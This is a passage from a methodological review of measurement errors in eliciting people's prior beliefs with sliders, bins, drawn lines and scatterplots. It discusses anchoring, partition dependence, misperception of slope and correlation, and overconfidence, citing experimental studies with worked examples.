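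### Showing no handle until the person clicks

The simplest remedy is an empty line on which the handle appears only when the person clicks. Angelike and Reips (2026), in *Measurement error is lower for visual analogue scales than for slider scales*, asked 222 people to each mark 26 percentages on a line from 0 to 100 per cent. One group clicked on an empty line, and the others dragged a handle that started at the left, centre or right. People who clicked made smaller errors, and their errors varied less.

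The experimenters had disabled clicking on the sliders, so the advantage of the empty line could come from clicking instead of dragging, from the missing handle, or from both. This hardly matters to a designer, because an empty line provides both. It matters more that these participants knew the number they had to mark. People who are unsure of their answer might be more influenced by a handle, in which case the test understates the benefit.

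Sliders that start without a handle can lead to missing data. In *Where Should I Start?*, few people skipped the question when the handle was missing from 7-point and 21-point scales, but more did so on the 101-point scale. A researcher can require an answer before the person continues, but some people may then click anywhere or leave. Angelike and Reips cite an experiment with ordinary sliders in which the odds of abandoning the survey were almost seven times as high as with buttons, and people with less education had the most trouble.

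Long, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Decoding Operators*, used a slider with no starting position to prevent anchoring in a study of how people read curves. A device for trend lines could likewise show only the axes until the respondent clicks to place a line, so that the first line comes from her and not from the designer.

### Bins and the pull towards an even spread

Bins create a different kind of default, because people who are unsure how to distribute their probability tend to spread it evenly over the categories they are shown. This even spread is known as an ignorance prior. As a result, people give an event more probability when the analyst splits it into more categories, an effect that Fox and Clemen called partition dependence in 2005.

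Zihlmann (2026), in *Compressed Beliefs*, describes the reported probability as a mixture:

report = (1 − α) × belief + α × default

The default is the number of categories in the event divided by the number of categories in the question. This is the slider formula with the default in place of the starting position and α in place of w.

Suppose the respondent is 90 per cent sure that income rises with schooling and puts a weight of 0.2 on the default. With two categories, "rises" and "does not rise", the default is 0.5 and she reports 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82. With four, "rises steadily", "stays level", "falls" and "rises and then falls", the default is 0.25 and she reports 0.77 for the first. Her belief hasn't changed, but an analyst who offers four categories will think she is less sure.

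Zihlmann estimated α in four experiments by randomly giving people different categories for the same event:

| What people judged | People | Default in each version | Average report | α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a computer had picked urn A | 104 | 33% / 50% | 45.6% / 50.0% | 0.26 |
| Whether they ranked first in a group of four | 101 | 25% / 50% | 21.6% / 37.7% | 0.64 |
| Football results at the 2022 World Cup | 415 | 50% / 67% | 54.1% / 61.6% | 0.45 |
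| German inflation between -2 and 2 per cent | 2,477 | 20% / 43% | 5.7% / 8.7% | 0.13 |

One version of the first experiment had two urns. The other split the second urn into two identical ones, which left the chance of urn A unchanged. The football bettors gave either one probability for "France wins or draws" or separate probabilities for a win and a draw. In every experiment, people gave the event more probability when its default was higher. This happened even in the first three experiments, which rewarded accurate reports, so paying for accuracy does not prevent the problem.

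In the ranking experiment, people who gave a probability for ranking first, against not ranking first, averaged 37.7 per cent. The correct average is 25, so they looked overconfident. People who gave a probability for each of the four ranks looked about right. After removing the default, Zihlmann gets 15.5 per cent for both groups, which would make them underconfident. Zihlmann points out that 15.8 per cent of participants named first as their most likely rank. The match with 15.5 is weaker support than it looks, because the share of people who expect to come first need not equal the average probability of coming first.

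The Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, ran the inflation experiment in June 2022, when inflation was 7.9 per cent. Its usual question has ten bins, two of them between -2 and 2 per cent. The other version had 14 bins, with six in that range. With the default removed, both groups' average probability is about 3.5 per cent.

### What the correction costs

Zihlmann recommends that researchers randomise the bins in every survey, estimate α and remove the default. In the urn experiment, where Bayes' rule gave the correct answer, the corrected report was at least as close to it as the original in about 80 per cent of cases. The average error was significantly smaller only after Zihlmann excluded answers that looked like simple mistakes.

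The correction assumes that α is the same whichever bins a person sees, and that the pull is equally strong for extreme and moderate beliefs. Zihlmann acknowledges that the second assumption may fail near 0 and 1. Researchers also can't take α from an earlier study, because it ranged from 0.13 to 0.64 across these four studies.

The correction is also meant for averages, so researchers can't safely use it to estimate one person's prior. If a respondent puts no probability on inflation between -2 and 2 per cent, the formula gives a corrected probability of -3 per cent with ten bins and -6 per cent with 14. An analyst with a single expert could ask the same question with two sets of bins, but the expert may remember the first answer and repeat it.

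Respondents might also have good reasons to follow the bins. If a central bank offers six narrow bins around zero, a person who knows little about inflation may infer that the bank considers low inflation likely. Her belief has then changed, and the correction would remove part of what she now believes. In the urn experiment, people knew all the relevant odds, so the categories could not give them such a hint, and the default's influence is harder to defend as reasonable.

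### Letting the respondent set the scale

Another remedy is to adapt the bins to the person. Kieren, Goldfayn-Frank and Trautmann (2024), in *A Choice-Based Approach to the Measurement of Inflation Expectations*, compared three methods in a sample of 811 people in the United Kingdom in September 2023, when inflation was about 6.3 per cent. One group used the fixed bins of the New York Fed's consumer survey, and another used bins centred on the forecast each person had just given.

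The remaining people used a method without bins, a version of bisection in which they chose between ranges instead of naming values. Each person first gave the lowest and highest inflation she thought possible, say 0 and 20 per cent. She then said whether inflation was more likely to fall between 0 and 10 or between 10 and 20. If she chose the upper half, she next chose between 0 to 15 and 15 to 20, and so on until the program found the value she thought inflation was equally likely to be above or below. The program then split the range on each side of that value in the same way.

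| | Fixed bins | Recentred bins | Choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average expected inflation | 5.1% | 6.3% | 6.2% |
| Average individual uncertainty (percentage points) | 3.8 | 3.1 | 1.5 |
| Correlation with the person's own forecast | 0.51 | 0.85 | 0.73 |

Fixed bins gave the lowest expectations, which is consistent with respondents being pulled towards a scale designed for low inflation. Recentring the bins on each person's forecast removed that gap but left most of the extra uncertainty. The mixture model predicts this, because an even spread centred on a person's forecast widens their distribution without shifting its average. The high correlation for recentred bins is partly built in, since the forecasts determined where the bins went.

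A survey of 4,018 Americans in November 2024 gave similar results. Expected inflation averaged 2.8 per cent with fixed bins and 4.0 per cent with choices, and the probability of deflation (falling prices) was 17 per cent with bins and 4 per cent with choices. When Kieren and colleagues showed people the probability of deflation that their answers implied, 42 per cent of those who used bins said it should be lower, compared with 18 per cent of those who made choices. Inflation was 2.6 per cent at the time, so the bins produced the more accurate forecast, but that is no reason to think they recorded people's beliefs better.

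Choices took slightly less time than bins in both surveys. The main drawback of choices is that each question depends on the last answer, so an early mistake affects every later question. People also answer more or less at random when the two options are about equally likely. Nobody knows whether the narrower distributions are closer to what people believe, because the surveys had no independent measure of people's uncertainty.

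### The ends of the axis

With bins of equal width, the ignorance prior spreads probability evenly over the whole axis, so its centre and width depend on where the designer puts the two ends. Suppose the respondent's belief about the correlation between schooling and income has a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and she puts a weight of 0.2 on the default. Three analysts who use different axes will record three different priors:

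| Axis | Recorded mean | Recorded standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 to 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| -0.15 to 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| -1 to 1 | 0.24 | 0.30 |

Here, using the full range from -1 to 1 triples the standard deviation, although that range seems the fairest choice because it rules nothing out. Nobody has shown that the weight would stay at 0.2 on all three axes. If people ignore distant bins completely, the effect will be smaller.

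The hotel-price experiment in *Anchoring and Subjective Belief Distributions* (Holm, Samahita and colleagues, 2024) may show the same pull towards the middle of the axis. American participants drew the distribution of prices for a hotel room in Rome on an axis from $0 to $799. Those who had seen no other number drew distributions with an average of $363, between the true average of $279.50 and the middle of the axis, $400. They may also have just thought that Rome was expensive, and because the experiment used only one axis, it cannot separate the two explanations. Holm and colleagues checked that their main results hold without the probability in the two end bins, but that check deals with people who ran out of room at the ends and does not test for a pull towards the middle.

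Asking for the lowest and highest plausible values first, as in the chips method, keeps the axis close to the person's belief. In the table, this would hold the standard deviation to 0.11. But the respondent then can't put any probability outside those limits, which she chose before thinking carefully. An analyst can reduce this problem by adding an empty bin or two at each end, though this pulls the respondent's answer outwards slightly more.

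### Tidy answers

People also favour neat answers. In *Documenting heritage language experience using questionnaires*, a study of people who speak a different language at home, slider answers seemed to cluster at the beginning, middle and end of the scale. Maineri and colleagues found more rounded answers when the slider displayed a number. Removing the number is therefore a tested way to reduce rounding, but respondents then can't enter an exact value they have in mind.

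Rounding a best guess from 0.33 to 0.3 matters little, but rounding a standard deviation from 0.14 to 0.1 almost doubles the weight that Bayes' rule gives to the prior.

A preference for symmetry can distort the prior more. Kim and colleagues found that 110 of 200 respondents built symmetric distributions, although many beliefs are lopsided. Suppose a respondent thinks that the slope of income on schooling is most likely 0.2, is almost certainly not negative, and could be as high as 1. A symmetric bell curve centred on 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.4 makes 1 plausible, but it puts about 31 per cent of the probability on negative slopes. Reducing the standard deviation to 0.1 largely avoids this but makes a slope of 1 practically impossible.

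In an experiment by Long and colleagues, participants moved a ball along a curve to the point that divided the area beneath it in half. Their answers were best explained as a compromise between that point and the curve's peak. This matters when respondents are asked for both the middle of a distribution and its most likely value to detect a lopsided belief, since the two differ when one tail is longer. Only 16 people remained after exclusions, but if the finding holds, respondents who place both points by eye will tend to put them too close together, making their beliefs look more symmetric than they are.

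Showing respondents a lopsided example would make clear that such shapes are allowed, but they might copy it, so an analyst who does this should show examples that lean each way.

### Numbers from outside the device

An anchor can also come from the instructions or an earlier question. In The New York Times' college chart, for instance, readers saw sample lines before they drew their own. *Anchoring and subjective belief distributions* (Holm, Samahita and colleagues, 2025) used two preregistered online experiments with 1,467 participants to study how a single number affects a whole belief distribution.

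The hotel-price study was the first of them, with 732 participants in five groups. Four groups first said whether the average price was higher or lower than an anchor, which was $134 for two groups and $546 for the other two. These were the lowest and highest real prices on the night in question, but participants didn't know that. For each anchor, one group then stated the average price and the other drew the distribution of prices over 16 bins with Click-and-Drag. The fifth group drew the distribution without an anchor.

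| | Low anchor | No anchor | High anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated average | $292 | | $481 |
| Average of the drawn distribution | $339 | $363 | $418 |
| Standard deviation of the drawn distribution | $141 | $151 | $134 |
| Skewness of the drawn distribution | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.05 |

The anchors moved stated averages by $189 but the averages of drawn distributions by only $80. Both anchors made the distributions narrower. The high anchor almost removed their skewness, which is positive when the right-hand tail is longer. The low anchor's effect on skewness was too small to distinguish from chance.

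These results fall between two simple accounts of how an anchor changes a distribution. In their plan for this experiment, Holm, Samahita and colleagues (2023) say that people might move every value part of the way towards the anchor, or might leave most of the distribution where it is and place some extra probability near the anchor. The high anchor moved the average about 30 per cent of the way from $363 to $546. If people had moved every value 30 per cent of the way to the anchor, the standard deviation would have fallen to about $106. If they had instead shifted 30 per cent of their probability to the anchor itself, it would have stayed at about $152. The observed standard deviation was $134.

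The distributions people drew showed how much they thought prices differ from room to room, not how unsure they were of the average price. The narrower distributions therefore show that people who had seen an anchor expected less variation in prices. An anchor might also narrow the distribution a respondent draws to show her uncertainty about a single correlation, but the experiment did not test that.

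### Why drawing weakens the anchor

Holm and colleagues had predicted that the anchor would matter less for distributions, partly because drawing one takes effort and leaves less capacity for anchoring. They withdrew that reason in July 2025 because earlier research suggested that people need effort to move away from an anchor, so a harder task should make anchoring worse. Their remaining explanation is that a single number resembles another single number more than it resembles a distribution.

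The pull towards an even spread could also bring the two groups closer together, by drawing both towards the middle of the axis, but it can't account for the whole difference. To shrink the gap from $189 to $80, people would have to put a weight of about 0.58 on the even spread, and their distributions would then have standard deviations of at least $175. The observed standard deviations are consistent with a weight of at most about 0.37, which would leave a gap of roughly $119.

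In tests, drawing a distribution reduced anchoring but did not eliminate it, and some of the reduction may come from a second bias that happens to work in the opposite direction. Drawing also takes respondents longer than stating a number. The anchor's influence persisted when people drew the distribution first and then stated the average, with their stated averages differing by about $145 depending on which anchor they had seen.

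Removing numbers from the instructions is safer, but respondents lose context they may need. Some researchers put anchors there on purpose. In *Anchoring-Based Causal Design (ABCD)*, Sulitzeanu-Kenan, Mandel and Rinott (2025) propose using them to shift people's beliefs at random, to study how beliefs affect decisions.

### What inattention looks like on each device

The second experiment repeated the first but replaced Click-and-Drag with typed numbers for each bin, similar to the New York Fed's survey. Holm and colleagues set out the plan for it in *Additional Sessions for "Anchoring and Subjective Belief Distributions"* (2024). They found that inattentive people produced flat distributions with Click-and-Drag but spiky ones when typing numbers, probably because the quickest way to reach a total of 100 is to type 100 in one box.

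An analyst who doesn't account for inattentive respondents will mistake their carelessness for ignorance on Click-and-Drag and for certainty with typed numbers. Suppose that everyone's belief about a correlation has a true standard deviation of 0.2, but that one respondent in ten isn't paying attention and gives a flat distribution on Click-and-Drag or puts everything in a single bin when typing numbers. On an axis from -1 to 1, the flat distribution has a standard deviation of about 0.58, and a distribution confined to one bin of width 0.1 has a standard deviation of about 0.03. The average standard deviation would be 0.24 with Click-and-Drag and 0.18 with typed numbers, a difference of about 30 per cent for the same people.

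Analysts can't simply delete flat answers as inattentive, because an honest person with no idea would also draw a flat distribution. Judging attention on a separate task is safer. Before the hotel question, participants in the first experiment practised by copying a histogram, and the median score was 99 out of 100. Holm and colleagues repeated their analysis without the tenth of participants who scored 40 or lower, and the anchoring effect on drawn distributions barely changed, from about $79 to $86. This kind of filter shrinks the sample and may remove people who were trying but found the device difficult.

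## Errors in seeing and setting slopes, correlations and spread

A device can record something that even an attentive respondent, unswayed by the starting position or axes, doesn't believe, because she and the researcher may interpret a setting differently. When she tilts a line on a chart of income against schooling, the researcher takes the slope to be the difference in average income per year of schooling, but she may have meant the direction in which the whole cloud of points seems to lie. Settings for correlation and uncertainty can be misinterpreted in the same way.

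### Lines fitted by eye

People who fit lines by eye tend to follow the long axis of the cloud of points (its principal axis) rather than the usual regression line, which is fitted by least squares. The least-squares line minimises the squared vertical distances between the points and the line. The principal axis minimises the squared perpendicular distances, and it is steeper than the least-squares line whenever the points don't lie exactly on a line.

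Mosteller and colleagues (1981) asked people to fit lines to four scatterplots by eye, using a transparent sheet etched with a straight line. The slopes were closer to that of the long axis of the point cloud than to the least-squares slope. Robinson, Howard and VanderPlas (2022), in *Eye Fitting Straight Lines in the Modern Era*, repeated the study with their version of "You Draw It". Thirty-five people drew trends through 131 plots of 30 points each. Their lines were also nearer the long axis, most clearly when the points were widely scattered.

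In *Can humans perform mental regression on a graph?*, Ciccione and Dehaene (2021) had people tilt a line with a trackpad to fit a scatterplot. Participants set slopes that were too steep for both rising and falling trends, and the excess grew with the noise and the number of points. Ciccione, Dehaene and Dehaene (2022) found the same bias in *Outlier Detection and Rejection in Scatterplots*, where 18 dots appeared for a tenth of a second. Anchoring on the line's starting position can't explain the bias, because the line always started out horizontal and anchoring would have made the slopes too flat.

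The long axis may not fully explain why people set slopes too steep. In *Beware of Validation by Eye*, Braun, Chang and colleagues (2024) had 64 people use a slider to set the slope of a line through 100 points. For a trend with a least-squares slope of 0.5, their results imply an average setting of about 0.62. The long axis of such a cloud has a slope of about 0.55, so it accounts for only about two-fifths of the excess.

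Dehaene (2025), in *La perception des graphiques*, suggests that people judge the trend of a scatterplot much as they judge the orientation of an object. In brain scans, the two tasks activated overlapping areas. People who see a scatterplot this way would have no reason to measure the distances between the points and the trend line vertically, because an object has no dependent variable.

### Why the two lines can be far apart

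Suppose schooling and income have the same spread on the chart and a correlation of 0.5. The least-squares slope then equals the correlation, 0.5. But the cloud of points looks the same if the two variables swap places, so its long axis lies along the diagonal, with a slope of 1. The long axis would also have a slope of 1 if the correlation were 0.1 or 0.9.

When the spreads differ, the slopes are

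least-squares slope = r × s_y / s_x

long-axis slope = (d + √(d² + 4c²)) / (2c)

where s_x and s_y are the standard deviations of the two variables, r is their correlation, d = s_y² − s_x² and c = r × s_x × s_y.

The long axis therefore depends on the proportions of the chart. Suppose the respondent expects 400 dollars a month for each year of schooling, with a correlation of 0.32. On a chart where the two variables spread equally far across the screen, the long axis of the cloud she has in mind rises by about 1,260 dollars per year of schooling. It rises by about 510 dollars if the chart is half as high, and by about 3,130 if it is twice as high. The least-squares slope is 400 in all three cases, so a low, wide chart is safer because its long axis is closer to that slope.

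These figures are for a weak correlation and a person who follows the long axis exactly. In the plots that Robinson and colleagues used, the correlations were roughly 0.85 or higher, and the slopes of the long axis and the regression line differed by less than 15 per cent. Ciccione and Dehaene tested a wider range and found that the excess in slope grows with noise, which fits the long-axis account.

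These participants all saw points, but a respondent on Line + Cone sees only a line. If she thinks about how much more people with extra schooling earn, she may well set the line at the average she has in mind. If she pictures a crowd of people and lays the line along it, her answer will be too steep. The experiments don't show which approach respondents take, because no experiment elicited a prior belief.

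Koonchanok and colleagues' device, which shows simulated grey points around a red trend line, can produce the opposite error. If x has a standard deviation of 0.5 and the red line has a slope of 0.5, the long axis of the grey cloud has a slope of about 1.28. A respondent who judges by the cloud will think the relationship is too steep and flatten the line.

Asking for the average income at two levels of schooling, as Kadane and colleagues did, avoids both errors because an average at a fixed value of x has only one meaning. Drawing vertical lines from the points to the trend line could also help. Braun and colleagues tested this by asking people whether a ready-made trend line was too steep, too flat or about right. The vertical lines reduced the bias towards steep trend lines, but neither they nor two other designs made people's judgements accurate enough to be useful.

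That result also casts doubt on the common check of showing the expert a fitted line and asking whether it looks right. Without the vertical lines, participants accepted a line that was too steep in more than half of the responses, even at the largest error in the study. For a true slope of 0.5, that line had a slope of about 0.74.

### How strong a correlation looks

On some devices, people judge how strong a correlation looks instead of tilting a line. Rensink and Baldridge (2010), in *The Perception of Correlation in Scatterplots*, studied these judgments with 20 observers and plots of 100 points. To avoid asking for numbers, they showed each observer one plot with no correlation and another with a perfect one, and the observer adjusted a third until its correlation seemed halfway between them. The adjusted plot was then paired with each original plot to find the correlations that seemed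 a quarter and three-quarters of the way, and so on.

The settings fit the curve

g(r) = ln(1 − b × r) / ln(1 − b)

where r is the actual correlation, g is how strong it looks on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect), and b measures the distortion. If b is close to zero, correlations look as strong as they are. The best fit was b = 0.875, so for a correlation of 0.5,

g(0.5) = ln(0.5625) / ln(0.125) ≈ 0.28

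A correlation of 0.5 looks just over a quarter of the way from none to perfect, and one of about 0.74 looks halfway.

Rensink and Baldridge also asked observers which of two plots was more correlated, to find the smallest difference that observers spotted three times out of four. This gave a similar value of b, 0.907. The table shows the results of both tasks.

| Actual correlation | How strong it looks | Smallest difference people reliably notice |
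|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| 0.7 | 0.46 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.74 | 0.05 |

People are least sensitive to weak correlations, such as the respondent's 0.32 between schooling and income. If she adjusts simulated points until they look right, she may not notice that the correlation is off by almost 0.2.

Rensink (2017), in *The Nature of Correlation Perception in Scatterplots*, repeated the experiment and then varied the plots. The best-fitting b was 0.90 for the repeat, 0.89 with only 25 points, 0.85 when the cloud was half as wide, and 0.93 when the points followed a uniform distribution. At these values, a correlation of 0.5 looks like 0.24 to 0.29, so on average the curve changes little across these plots.

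People tend to see correlations in scatterplots as weaker than they are, and the effect on an elicited prior depends on the task. If a respondent is shown a scatterplot with a correlation of 0.5 and asked how strong it is, she will answer too low. If she believes the relationship is halfway to perfect and adjusts a scatterplot until it looks that way, she will set the correlation to 0.74, which is too high. If her belief comes from scatterplots she has seen, the two distortions should cancel, because she is matching one picture to another.

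These answers may not be mistakes. Sher et al. (2017), in *On the Reliability of Perceiving Correlation Indices using Scatterplots*, prefer to call the gap an "offset", because a formula for correlation isn't the only legitimate measure of how related two things are. Rensink and Baldridge's averages also fit the square of the correlation fairly well. The square is the share of the variation in one variable that a linear function of the other accounts for. A respondent who takes "strength" in this sense would be right to answer 0.25 when the correlation is 0.5, but a researcher who recorded that answer as the correlation would understate it.

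The blank space around the points also affects how strong a correlation looks. Dehaene describes a 1982 experiment in which Cleveland, Diaconis and McGill changed the range of the axes so that the same data formed a larger or smaller cloud inside the frame. People judged the correlation to be stronger when the cloud was smaller. *Evaluating Perceptual Bias During Geometric Scaling of Scatterplots* (2019) attributes this to the wider blank margins. On a device with simulated points, wide margins would make every relationship look stronger than it is, so respondents would set weaker relationships than they believe in.

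Rensink found little change when the cloud was narrower, which seems to contradict this. But the observers always compared plots of the same format, on a scale that ran from no correlation to a perfect one within that format. A change that made all the plots look more correlated might not show up on such a scale.

### What the uncertainty slider controls

Misunderstanding the uncertainty slider could do more damage than a small error in the slope. In the model behind Koonchanok and colleagues' device, the slider sets σ, the standard deviation of the slope, but the device's figure caption describes it as controlling the spread of points around the trend line. These are different beliefs, since a person can be sure of the slope and still expect wide scatter.

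The picture doesn't make clear which is meant, because the slider hardly changes the scatter. If the program draws a separate slope and intercept for every point, the standard deviation of the points around the red line is

√(0.1² + 0.5² + x² × σ²)

where 0.1 is the fixed spread of the intercept and 0.5 is the fixed spread of the points. At x = 1, this is 0.51 when σ is zero and 0.59 when σ is 0.29, the average setting in their first test. At x = 0.5 it goes from 0.51 to only 0.53, and at x = 0 it doesn't change at all. Even if all the points were at x = 1, the spread in a picture of 30 points would vary by about 0.07 from one refresh to the next through chance alone, which is nearly as much as the slider's whole effect.

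As written, the model has a single slope for all the points in a picture, so the scatter around each picture's line is always 0.5. The slider changes only how much the tilt of the cloud varies from one picture to the next. To see what the slider does, a respondent has to compare the tilt across several pictures.

A respondent who thinks the slider sets the scatter could end up with almost any σ. If she expects incomes to vary widely and wants a spread of 0.8 at x = 1, she has to raise σ to about 0.62 (assuming a separate slope for each point). The researcher will then expect her to move nine-tenths of the way towards the estimate from a survey with a standard error of 0.2, however sure she is of the slope. If she expects the points to lie close to the line, she will drag the slider to zero and still see a spread of 0.51, and the researcher will record that no data could change her mind.

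The number of simulated points also affects how certain a trend looks. In *Trend judgment as a perceptual building block of graphicacy and mathematics*, 3,943 adults decided online whether scatterplots were rising or falling. They were more accurate with steeper slopes, less noise and more points. Their answers followed the t-value, the statistic that researchers use to test whether a slope differs from zero:

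t = r × √((n − 2) / (1 − r²))

For a correlation of 0.3, the t statistic is about 1.3 with 20 points and 3.1 with 100. Plots with 100 points will therefore make the direction of the relationship look clear. Respondents who are unsure of the direction may raise σ until the plots reflect their doubt, although only the number of points has changed.

In the version with two sliders, Koonchanok and colleagues labelled the second one as a confidence level, which is also ambiguous. For three example questions, they report an average σ of about 0.15 for social media use and sleep, 0.17 for alcohol and stress, and 0.24 for the length of people's first and last names. For the names, the average best guess was a slope of 0.03, and answers were among the most consistent. One would expect people to be surest about this question, since few have any reason to think the lengths are related, yet it had the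 largest σ of the three. Perhaps participants took confidence in the relationship to mean confidence that there is one. Three averages are too few to settle this, but they are a reason to be careful with the paper's finding that people were overconfident.

A recovery test that varies the two kinds of uncertainty separately could show how people read the slider. Some participants would learn about relationships with a well-known slope and widely scattered points, and others about relationships with an uncertain slope and little scatter. If the first group set the slider higher than the second, they would be using it to express scatter. Separate controls would let respondents see the difference, but would give them one more thing to set.

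### Shaky hands and repeated settings

Some error comes from the act of drawing. Robinson and colleagues note that people drawing with a mouse look at the screen while their hand moves elsewhere, and that they had to draw slowly for the program to record every point. Some participants may have used trackpads, where finger pressure can affect the line. On the less noisy plots, people started in about the right place, drifted away from the regression line and corrected themselves towards the end.

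Shaky hands matter less on a device where people tilt a straight line. If the line turns around the centre of a chart 400 pixels wide, a slip of five pixels at one end changes the slope by 0.025. This is small compared with a prior standard deviation of 0.2, and the person can correct the slip if she notices it.

Variation in judgement is larger. Rensink and Baldridge asked their observers to find some of the same points again, using different reference plots. The first and second estimates differed significantly in three of 60 comparisons, as many as expected by chance. Each estimate was the average of four settings and had a standard error of about 0.04, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.08 for single settings by the same person.

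This is probably the best case. Rensink and Baldridge had already replaced four people whose settings were too inconsistent or covered too narrow a range, and the observers had plots in front of them and repeated the task in the same study. A respondent who gives her opinion about schooling and income in March and again in June has no plot to look at, and her opinion may really have changed. If she repeats the task after five minutes, she may just remember where she put the line.

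Whether an error of 0.08 matters depends on how much people disagree. Psychologists measure reliability as

reliability = variance of beliefs / (variance of beliefs + variance of errors)

If people's beliefs about a correlation have a standard deviation of 0.4, the reliability is 0.96. If nearly everyone agrees and the standard deviation is 0.1, the reliability falls to 0.61, even though the device and the size of the errors are the same. Answers from two devices with this lower reliability would correlate at 0.61 at most, even if both devices measured the same belief without bias. This could explain part of the weak agreement between Line + Cone and the choice task, whose best guesses had correlations of 0.12 to 0.45. It couldn't explain all of it unless the errors were much larger than those in Rensink and Baldridge's study.

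### Correcting one person's answer

If people misjudge correlations in a predictable way, a researcher could try to undo the error. Turning Rensink and Baldridge's curve around gives

r = (1 − (1 − b)^g) / b

so a respondent who says that a plot looks 0.28 strong gets a corrected answer of 0.5. This is reasonable for a group, but it can make an individual's answer worse.

People differ in how much they misjudge correlations. Rensink's 95 per cent confidence interval for the average b in the repeat experiment, 0.85 to 0.95, implies that about two-thirds of individuals have values between roughly 0.76 and 0.98. Over that range, the corrected value for an answer of 0.28 could be anywhere from 0.43 to 0.67. Rensink also replaced two or three people in each experiment, nearly all of whom had a b close to zero when they adjusted plots, so they saw correlations roughly as they were. If one of them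 answered 0.28, the correction would change an accurate answer to 0.5.

The correction also magnifies noise, multiplying small errors in answers near zero by about 2.4. Because the correction is nonlinear, the result also depends on whether answers are averaged before or after it. If two people answer 0.1 and 0.5, correcting each answer and then averaging gives 0.48, while averaging first gives 0.53.

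A calibration curve from one test may not suit another, because people's estimates of almost any quantity drift towards the middle of the range they are working with. *Uncertainty and prior assumptions rather than innate logarithmic encoding explain nonlinear number* (Cicchini et al., 2021) concludes that this kind of context effect, rather than a fixed distortion, explains why people misplace numbers on a line. If answers move a fifth of the way to the middle, an answer of 0.3 would come from a belief of 0.25 in a test with correlations from 0 to 1, but from a belief of 0.375 in a test with correlations from -1 to 1. Applying the first test's curve to a device with the second range would therefore lower the answer when it should be raised.

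Chang, Malitek and colleagues report in *Early Stage Eye-fixations Reveal Belief-Driven Bias in Correlation Perception* that people's existing beliefs affect how correlated a scatterplot looks to them. If the test uses plots labelled "schooling" and "income", its curve will therefore mix the device's error with the effect of participants' beliefs, but a curve from unlabelled plots may not describe how people respond to labelled ones.

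The researcher could instead measure each respondent's error by having her copy known correlations before the real question. If single settings vary by 0.08, ten targets would give her average error to within about 0.025. The researcher would learn much less about how that error changes between weak and strong correlations, and Rensink's observers needed an hour to complete both tasks. Copying also wouldn't reveal whether a respondent misunderstands the slider, since she can match a picture without knowing what the slider stands for.

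Another approach is to change the plot instead of correcting the respondent's answer. In *Adjusting Point Size to Facilitate More Accurate Correlation Perception in Scatterplots*, Strain, Stewart and colleagues (2023) asked 150 people to rate correlations in scatterplots and found that they were most accurate when a non-linear formula made some of the points smaller. A designer could draw simulated points this way, so that respondents see weak correlations more accurately while they set their priors. But the change affects everyone, so people who already see correlations accurately would probably overestimate them.

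## Accuracy and overconfidence of elicited priors

Even an accurately recorded prior will mislead an analyst if the respondent is much surer than her knowledge justifies. Researchers can detect such overconfidence only by comparing many answers with known facts.

### Counting hits

A person is well calibrated if her stated confidence matches how often she is right. Across many questions, her 80 per cent intervals should contain the truth 80 per cent of the time. If they contain it less often, they are too narrow and she is overconfident.

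Suppose a respondent gives 80 per cent intervals for ten different slopes, and large surveys later show that five of the intervals contain the true value. If she were perfectly calibrated, she would expect eight to contain it, and five or fewer would do so only about 3 per cent of the time, so this result is fairly good evidence of overconfidence. Six would be much weaker evidence, because a perfectly calibrated respondent would get six or fewer about 12 per cent of the time.

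Her prior for the slope of income on schooling can't be scored this way, because her hit rate on one question can only be 0 or 100 per cent, whatever her calibration. The prior's 80 per cent interval runs from 0.14 to 0.66, so the census result of 0.05 in the earlier example counts as a miss. A perfectly calibrated person misses one time in five, and a person whose intervals contain the truth only half the time misses one time in two. The miss therefore favours serious overconfidence over perfect calibration by a factor of only 2.5.

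Asking a hundred people about the same slope adds little evidence about calibration, since the intervals of people who have read the same newspaper article will tend to capture or miss the true value together. Hit rates are also not very informative without the interval widths, because a person can score exactly 80 per cent by giving uselessly wide intervals for eight questions and absurd ones that are sure to miss for the other two.

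Most people's intervals are too narrow. Welsh and Begg (2018), in *More-or-less elicitation (MOLE)*, note that 80 per cent ranges typically contain the truth less than half the time, for experts as well as novices. If errors follow a normal curve around the best guess, a person whose 80 per cent intervals contain the truth half the time should have made them 1.9 times as wide. An analyst who used that person's prior in Bayes' rule would give it about 3.6 times the weight it should have.

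### Asking about the whole range

The question's format affects how overconfident people look. *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment* (Haran, Moore and Morewedge, 2010) compared ordinary interval questions with Subjective Probability Interval Estimates (SPIES), in which people give a probability to every bin across the full range of possible answers. Software then builds an interval by starting at the most probable bin and adding neighbours until it reaches 90 per cent, taking only part of the last bin if necessary. For example, if someone gives 8, 23, 48 and 21 per cent to four ten-point bins between 40 and 80, the 90 per cent interval runs from 50 to about 79.

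This table shows how often the 90 per cent intervals contained the truth.

| What people estimated | People | Interval stated directly | SPIES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature in Pittsburgh a month ahead | 103 | 74% | 88% |
| Temperature in Washington a month ahead | 116 | 29% | 74% |
| Year each US president first won election | 334 | 54% | 77% |

SPIES did better every time, but it brought people close to 90 per cent only in the Pittsburgh experiment. The two weather experiments are less informative than their sample sizes suggest, because participants in each answered almost the same question. The actual temperatures fell between 67°F and 73°F in one and between 31°F and 40°F in the other. The experiment on presidents is a better test because it had 16 different questions, with answers spread across the twentieth century.

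In all three experiments, the midpoints of the intervals were about as far from the truth with SPIES as with direct questions, so SPIES didn't improve people's best guesses. Most of the gain came from wider intervals, which for the presidents averaged 36 years with SPIES and 18 with direct questions.

Haran and colleagues think that SPIES makes people consider values they would otherwise overlook. But the pull towards an even spread over the bins could also widen the intervals. Suppose someone is certain of the decade in which a president was first elected, but puts a weight of 0.2 on an even spread over the ten decades. She reports 82 per cent for that decade and 2 per cent for each of the others. The software has to add four more decades to reach 90 per cent, so she gets a 50-year interval despite being certain of the decade.

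Haran and colleagues found a sign that using SPIES changes how people think. People who had already answered eight questions with SPIES then gave wider direct intervals (21 years) than people who began with direct intervals (16 years). If the format alone were responsible, the effect should have disappeared when the format changed.

### Wider distributions and firmer opinions

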